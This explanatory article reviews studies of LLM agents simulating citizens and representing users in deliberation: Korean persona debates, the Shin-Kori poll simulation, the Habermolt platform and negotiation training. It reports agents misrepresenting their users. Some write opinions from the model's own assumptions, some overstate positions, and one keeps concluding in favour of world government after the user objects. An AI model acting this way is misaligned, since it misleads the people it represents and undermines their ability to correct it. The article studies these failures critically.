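The researchers took 640 invented personas from a collection based on Korean census data, four for each combination of sex, age group, education and region. Each persona included a short life story. The main model, GPT-6-sol, answered eight policy questions as each persona, choosing between two positions on each question. The questions came from two national surveys of about 3,000 people each. The researchers repeated this with five other models. Most of the six models are recent, but all ran without step-by-step reasoning.

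For each demographic group, Jang and colleagues compared the share of personas that chose a position with the share of people who did. The average gap was 29 percentage points. Nearly all the personas preferred flexible working hours to higher parental-leave pay, while 61% of people did. Only 11% of the personas preferred tax benefits for families to cash payments, compared with 56% of people.

The personas also gave no useful information about which groups were more supportive. In 110 comparisons between two groups, they matched the direction of the human difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times. They did no better when the human difference was larger than 5 points. In the American election study, Claude exaggerated the gap between men and women but got its direction right. None of the six models in the Korean study matched the direction in more than half of the comparisons.

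Adding demographics to the prompt cut the average gap per question from 41 points with no persona to 30, but adding a life story as well left it about the same, at 31. The life stories were invented, so they contained no information about what any real Korean thinks about parental leave.

The human figures came from questionnaires with five to nine ranked options, which the researchers had reduced to two. The gap was just as large when the personas filled in the original questionnaires, which suggests that this reduction did not create it. On the original questionnaires, two personas with the same demographics picked the same first and second choices 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people with the same demographics.

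### Debating alone

The personas then debated in groups of six, with three on each side. In each of three rounds, every agent read the discussion so far and wrote two to four sentences. The researchers privately asked each agent for its position before the debate and after every round.

The debates looked like real deliberation. Judge models classified 70% of first-round contributions and 94% of third-round contributions as responses to a specific earlier point. Agents gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first contribution and 4.1 over the whole debate. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides.

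To test whether the agents had persuaded one another, Jang and colleagues ran the same groups as *sealed monologues*. Each agent again wrote three contributions, but it could see only its own earlier ones. The table shows the average number of agents, out of six, that supported the first position at the end, for four of the questions put to GPT-6-sol. Every group started with three agents supporting that position.

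| First position or second position | After debate | After monologues |
|---|---|---|
| Environment first or economic growth first | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Stronger penalties or voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| More childcare support or a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits or cash payments | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In five of the six models, the average difference between debates and monologues was within half an agent per group. Other agents did have some influence. For GPT-6-sol, a group's debate and monologue results differed by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologues did. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been closely divided.

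Repeating the survey without any writing changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split. Writing about the question therefore seems to have moved the agents, usually towards the side that most personas had chosen in the survey. On six of seven questions, groups that began unanimous on either side ended close to where the evenly split groups ended. If the parents' agents behaved like this, their discussion would reach much the same conclusion whoever the parents were.

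Adding the line "You support the … side" to the prompt before an agent's first contribution cut the share of GPT-6-sol agents that changed sides from about half to 1% or less. For the other models, the share fell to between 1% and 27%. After that, agents seem to have kept to their side because of what they had already said. In a smaller test, agents argued their assigned side at the start and none abandoned it, but 47% changed sides when their own contributions were hidden before they were asked for a final position. Hiding the contributions of another agent on the same side made no difference.

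This is a problem for any agent that works from notes. If the notes include the parent's position, her agent will probably behave like the agents with the extra line. How easily it changes position would then depend on the prompt's wording, when it should depend on how open she is to persuasion. The same wording would also make the agents of stubborn and open-minded users equally hard to persuade.

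A reader would not see this in the transcripts, because groups where no agent changed sides scored at least as high on justification, respect and responding to others as groups where many did.

### The Shin-Kori poll

Jang and colleagues also simulated a deliberation whose real result is known. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Panel members answered surveys before receiving any information, after studying the arguments, and after a three-day discussion.

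The organisers had drawn the panel from a larger first survey and later released that survey's records. The researchers sampled 498 of those records to match the panel's initial opinions, sex and age. Each agent was therefore based on a real respondent, though not necessarily a panel member. Its persona included the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party, but not their opinion on the reactors. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again and debated in groups of six. The table shows the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

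| | At the start | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 |

The real panel favoured resuming construction, but every simulated panel ended with a majority for halting it. Sealed monologues produced results within 9 points of those from the debates.

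The real panel's percentages look steady because they exclude undecided members, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. The figures imply that support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57% of the whole panel, and support for halting from about 28% to 39%. Deliberation mainly helped people make up their minds. When the agents could reserve judgement, between 11% and 67% of them did so at the start, depending on the model.

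The agents ordered groups more accurately than the invented personas had. When two groups of real respondents differed by more than 5 points, the agents put them in the right order in at least 17 of 21 comparisons. Knowing each respondent's party may have helped them. The agents' estimates for each group were still wrong by 10 to 32 points on average.

Telling the agents their respondents' real initial answers brought the final percentages closer to the panel's, mostly because the agents took the side they were told to take. Among agents that had answered differently after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% ended on the side named in the prompt.

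In another test, Jang and colleagues gave each agent an argument against its position and varied only the stated source. With GPT-6-sol, 18% of agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 75% when it had no stated source. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own previous contribution, 93% changed sides. In every model, the argument was less persuasive when attributed to another participant than when it had no stated source. An agent that discounts an argument because a participant made it is badly suited to deliberation, although people may also trust some sources more than others.

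All the models had learned that the real panel recommended resuming construction. Replacing the reactors' name with a fictional one brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel, so having learned the panel's recommendation doesn't explain the mismatch.

The simulation was much simpler than the real event, which had moderators, expert presentations and questions. The agents also knew only five facts about each respondent. Agents built from two-hour interviews would probably start much closer to people's real opinions. More information about a person seems less likely to change how a model treats other participants' arguments, although letting the model reason before answering might. The organisers released no individual answers from the later surveys, so nobody can check whether an agent changed its mind when a particular panel member did.

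### Habermolt in use

On Habermolt, the agents represent people who can read and correct what the agents write. When Low and colleagues analysed the platform, it had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions.

An agent uses a single set of notes, its *memory*, in every deliberation it joins. When it joins one on its own, it writes an opinion of two to four sentences from this memory. The prompt requires a clear position in the first sentence and the strongest reason in the second. It forbids the word "however" and any attempt to present both sides. If the memory gives no clear signal, the agent should write that it has no clear position. If a user instead sends her agent to a particular deliberation, it first interviews her on that topic.

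The *Schulze method* picks the winning statement from the agents' rankings. It compares statements two at a time and resolves any cycles. Suppose nine agents rank three statements, A, B and C. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4, so every statement loses to another. The Schulze method gives each chain of victories the strength of its weakest link. A's strongest chain to B is its direct win, with a strength of 6. B's only chain to A goes through C and has a strength of 5, so A ranks above B. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct win over A has a strength of 5, so A also ranks above C and wins.

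When someone adds a statement, the platform places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. It then recalculates the winner, so the result can change at any time without a meeting. The Schulze method follows pairwise majorities, so it lacks the Borda count's guarantee against random errors in predicted rankings.

Low and colleagues had no independent record of what users would have written, so they measured how similar the opinions in each deliberation were to one another. They converted each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the *cosine similarity* of each pair, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 agents acting on their own began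 their opinions with "Technical safety governance is".

This is consistent with agents filling gaps in their notes with the model's own assumptions, but doesn't prove that they do. Only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, and users who chose to give one may already have had more unusual views. The strict rules for writing opinions could also make them more alike. However, agents that users ran on their own software, with their choice of model and prompt, had a similarity of 0.747. More varied opinions also wouldn't necessarily represent users more faithfully.

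Agents with longer memories wrote slightly more typical opinions. The correlation between memory length and an opinion's similarity to the others was 0.15. A long memory may contain nothing about the topic, which would explain why a short interview on the topic seems to help more.

### Agreeable or specific statements

A group might want a statement that its members recognise as their own and that is specific enough to act on. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one, using the opinions from ten deliberations. For each agent, a judge model read the user's profile and the agent's opinion, then chose between a method's statement and a baseline that a single model wrote from all the opinions. A judge also rated how actionable each statement was from 1 to 5, where 1 is a statement of pure principle and 4 is specific enough for a civil servant to draft a regulation from it. The table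 shows the two methods at the extremes.

| | Preferred to the basic statement (GPT judge / Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge / Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Low and colleagues conclude that the two goals conflict. This makes sense, because "children need protection online" will offend fewer people than a rule that closes the accounts of all under-15s within 30 days. But the size of the conflict depends heavily on which model judges the statements. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge, the specific statements lost most of their comparisons with the basic ones, whereas with Claude Haiku 4.5 they won almost as often as Habermolt's did.

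Both judge models relied on the profiles and opinions that the agents had written, and no users were consulted, so a statement could score well by matching a mistaken account of what someone thinks. Ten deliberations and two small judge models can't establish which method people would find more representative.

### Correction as a safeguard

Low and Duys want each agent to return to its user after deliberating, so that the user, who was absent, can correct what it wrote. But of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted by Habermolt, only 8 had ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote, or may never have looked at it.

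The platform sends each user a weekly email that highlights one of her agent's recent actions. A judge model compares these actions with the agent's memory and selects the one most likely to misrepresent her. This can catch an agent that departs from its memory, but not one whose memory omits something important, such as the parent's objection to identity checks.

To catch that error herself, she would need to see the proposal, the opinion, the notes behind it and the agent's ranking of the statements. The opinion alone could mislead her, because it might express her concern for children's mental health very well even if the agent's top-ranked statement was one that required identity documents.

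Users explained few of their corrections. Low and colleagues recorded 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what it had got wrong, about half of them after a special reminder. Some users softened claims that were too strong, such as by changing "essential" to "supporting". Others added a consideration the agent had left out, and one asked for simpler language. The first two kinds of error are to be expected from a prompt that forbids "however". The rule was meant to stop agents from writing bland, balanced opinions, but many people's real opinions are qualified, like the parent's "yes to the ban, but not with identity checks".

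Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with a saved revision. In one of the other three, the user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent accepted the point in its next draft but still concluded in favour of world government, and the user gave up.

A successful correction may update the agent's memory and improve its future opinions, but Habermolt can't find and fix earlier opinions that contained the same mistake. The more active an agent is, the more its user has to check. If the agent has joined five deliberations a week and the parent notices an error after eight weeks, up to 40 contributions may need checking. Low and colleagues propose dividing the memory into separate notes and recording which contributions each note influenced. The parent could then correct the note about the ban and see every opinion that relied on it.

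Habermolt can't tell a misreport from a change of mind, and the two call for different responses. If an agent misreported a user's view, its past contributions were wrong when it made them, and the platform should correct them or at least tell the other participants. If the user has changed her mind, the contributions were faithful at the time. Her new view should count in open deliberations, but it isn't a reason to rewrite the record of closed ones.

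Correcting an agent's mistake can't protect anyone if the group has already acted on it. A school association could treat the agents' result as provisional and give parents a fixed time to object before it spends any money. Parents would still have to read the proposal, but reviewing it by a single deadline is less work than checking a continuous stream of opinions.

### Negotiation between opposed personas

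Developers can also train agents to reach agreement. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, wanted models to become better at resolving conflicts between values. They generated 1,100 dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants to minimise costs and another that wants to maximise quality. In each negotiation, Qwen3-14B played one persona and a frozen copy of the same model played the other:

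1. The two took turns to propose solutions, for up to seven turns each.
2. A judge model decided after each turn whether they had agreed on a concrete plan.
3. If they had, the model being trained wrote a summary of the solution, and a judge scored it from 0 to 5. If they hadn't, the score was 0.
4. The program ran eight negotiations for each dilemma and made the dialogues that scored above the average of the eight more likely.

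The judge didn't score how well the solution served each persona. It scored "Collective Agency", an objective that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality.

During training, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of turns fell from 2.3 to 1.9. Another model preferred the trained model's solutions to the original model's 57% to 63% of the time, depending on how the models generated their text. No people evaluated the solutions. Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may mean premature compromise.

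The scoring rule encourages such compromise. Suppose seven of eight negotiations reach an agreement that scores 4, and the eighth scores 0 because the model refuses to give up something its persona considers essential. The average is 3.5 and the standard deviation is about 1.3. The training signal is the score minus the average, divided by the standard deviation, or about +0.4 for each agreement and −2.6 for the refusal. The model learns to avoid refusing, whether or not the persona had good reason to refuse. If the parent's agent were trained this way, it might well accept identity checks because everyone else had.

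One of the dilemmas shows how two personas can agree without resolving their conflict. A client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona wants to protect the client's confidentiality and the other wants justice for the prisoner. The trained model proposes guiding the client towards confessing voluntarily. This satisfies both personas only if the client confesses. Real people with these values would still disagree about what the therapist should do if the client refuses.

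Agreement between synthetic personas can therefore show that a model accepts some proposal when playing either side. It is very weak evidence that people would accept the proposal, because both sides share one model's assumptions and neither bears any consequences. The proposal could still be a useful draft, which could be tested by showing it to people who hold the opposed views. Anantaprayoon and colleagues recommend using such systems to aid decisions that people remain responsible for.

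### Arguments that speak for nobody

Simulated discussions may be useful even if they represent no one, because an argument can be worth considering however many people hold it. If a simulated debate about the ban includes the point that some children's only friends are online, the parent can judge that point for herself. Since she then casts her own vote, the model's errors about her don't matter.

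Jang and colleagues consider this use more promising than simulating a public, since their agents produced varied reasons and most gave reasons for both sides. They note that they couldn't test whether the agents had missed important arguments, because surveys record people's opinions and not their arguments. The quality of arguments is also difficult to measure. Two of the researchers scored how well the same contributions were justified, and their scores agreed only slightly more often than expected by chance.

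Judges rated the sealed monologues at least as well justified as the debates, which also weakens the case for simulating a debate. A developer who wants a list of arguments might get an equally good one by asking a model directly.

The main risk is missing arguments. A list with five points on each side can look balanced yet omit the one that matters most to Carla. Gudiño-Rosero built agents from the records of political parties and suggests that the agents may have captured left-wing arguments more accurately than socially conservative ones. A city could reduce this risk by asking residents what is missing before anyone uses the list.

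An AI system can also help people deliberate by talking with them individually. In *Beyond the Townhall* (Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026), 200 people received information about a plan to redesign a street, talked to two chatbots, and then voted on the plan themselves. One chatbot answered factual questions and the other raised trade-offs. The experiment tested how the presentation of the information affected recall and conversation, so it doesn't show that the chatbots improved anyone's judgement. It does show how a model can explain and question while people make the decision. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* warns that the same tool can strengthen people's ability to deliberate in one setting and replace it in another.

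### Conditions for use in policy

Governments could also use simulated citizens to choose how real citizens should deliberate. *A replica for our democracies* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2025) discusses using digital twins to compare methods of selecting participants, running discussions and making decisions. Experiments with real citizens on these questions are expensive, ethically difficult and often too small to give clear answers.

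The Korean results suggest that designers should test such twins before using them to compare discussion formats. If agents reach the same conclusion whether or not they can read one another's contributions, the comparison will reveal little about how the formats would affect people. A format might even come out ahead because its instructions happened to restate each agent's position. Designers should therefore also run a version of every simulated discussion in which the agents cannot read one another's contributions, and check that the twins reproduce changes of opinion in at least one real deliberation.

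Simulations may be easier to justify when people already agree on the goal. In *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (2025), a study of emergency planning, an official said the policy of protecting life and property was already fixed and planners were looking for better ways to carry it out. They might learn from a simulated crowd that an exit is too narrow. But a simulation can't settle a dispute about goals, such as whether to ban social media for children.

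Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for simulations that inform public decisions:

- *Don't treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results.* Past discrimination shapes the data against which developers would normally check a model. Developers should also check it against what members of the group report about their own lives, and state which differences within the group it can't capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out of the simulation and record the omission prominently.
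- *Don't simulate people without their participation.* Those affected should help to choose the scenarios and the outcomes that count before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal opportunity to dispute them.
- *Don't simulate without accountability.* The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it. Whoever commissioned it should not control the checking, and people it affects need a way to challenge its use.

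Accuracy would not be enough to satisfy these conditions, because an accurate simulation can still do harm. Luo and colleagues give the example of a model of how immigrants respond to policy, which one government could use to improve access to healthcare and another to plan deportations. They also warn that a result can gain authority once it enters an official record, so that later models are built on a rough estimate as if it were an established fact.

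Luo and colleagues wrote these conditions for simulated populations. Habermolt partly meets the second condition, since its users choose to take part and can correct their agents. It would not meet the third if a city acted on one of its consensus statements and nobody was accountable for misrepresenting a parent. Meeting the conditions also takes a lot of work. A city that involves residents in designing, checking and interpreting a simulation has already done much of what consulting them requires, so for a small decision it may be simpler to ask them directly.
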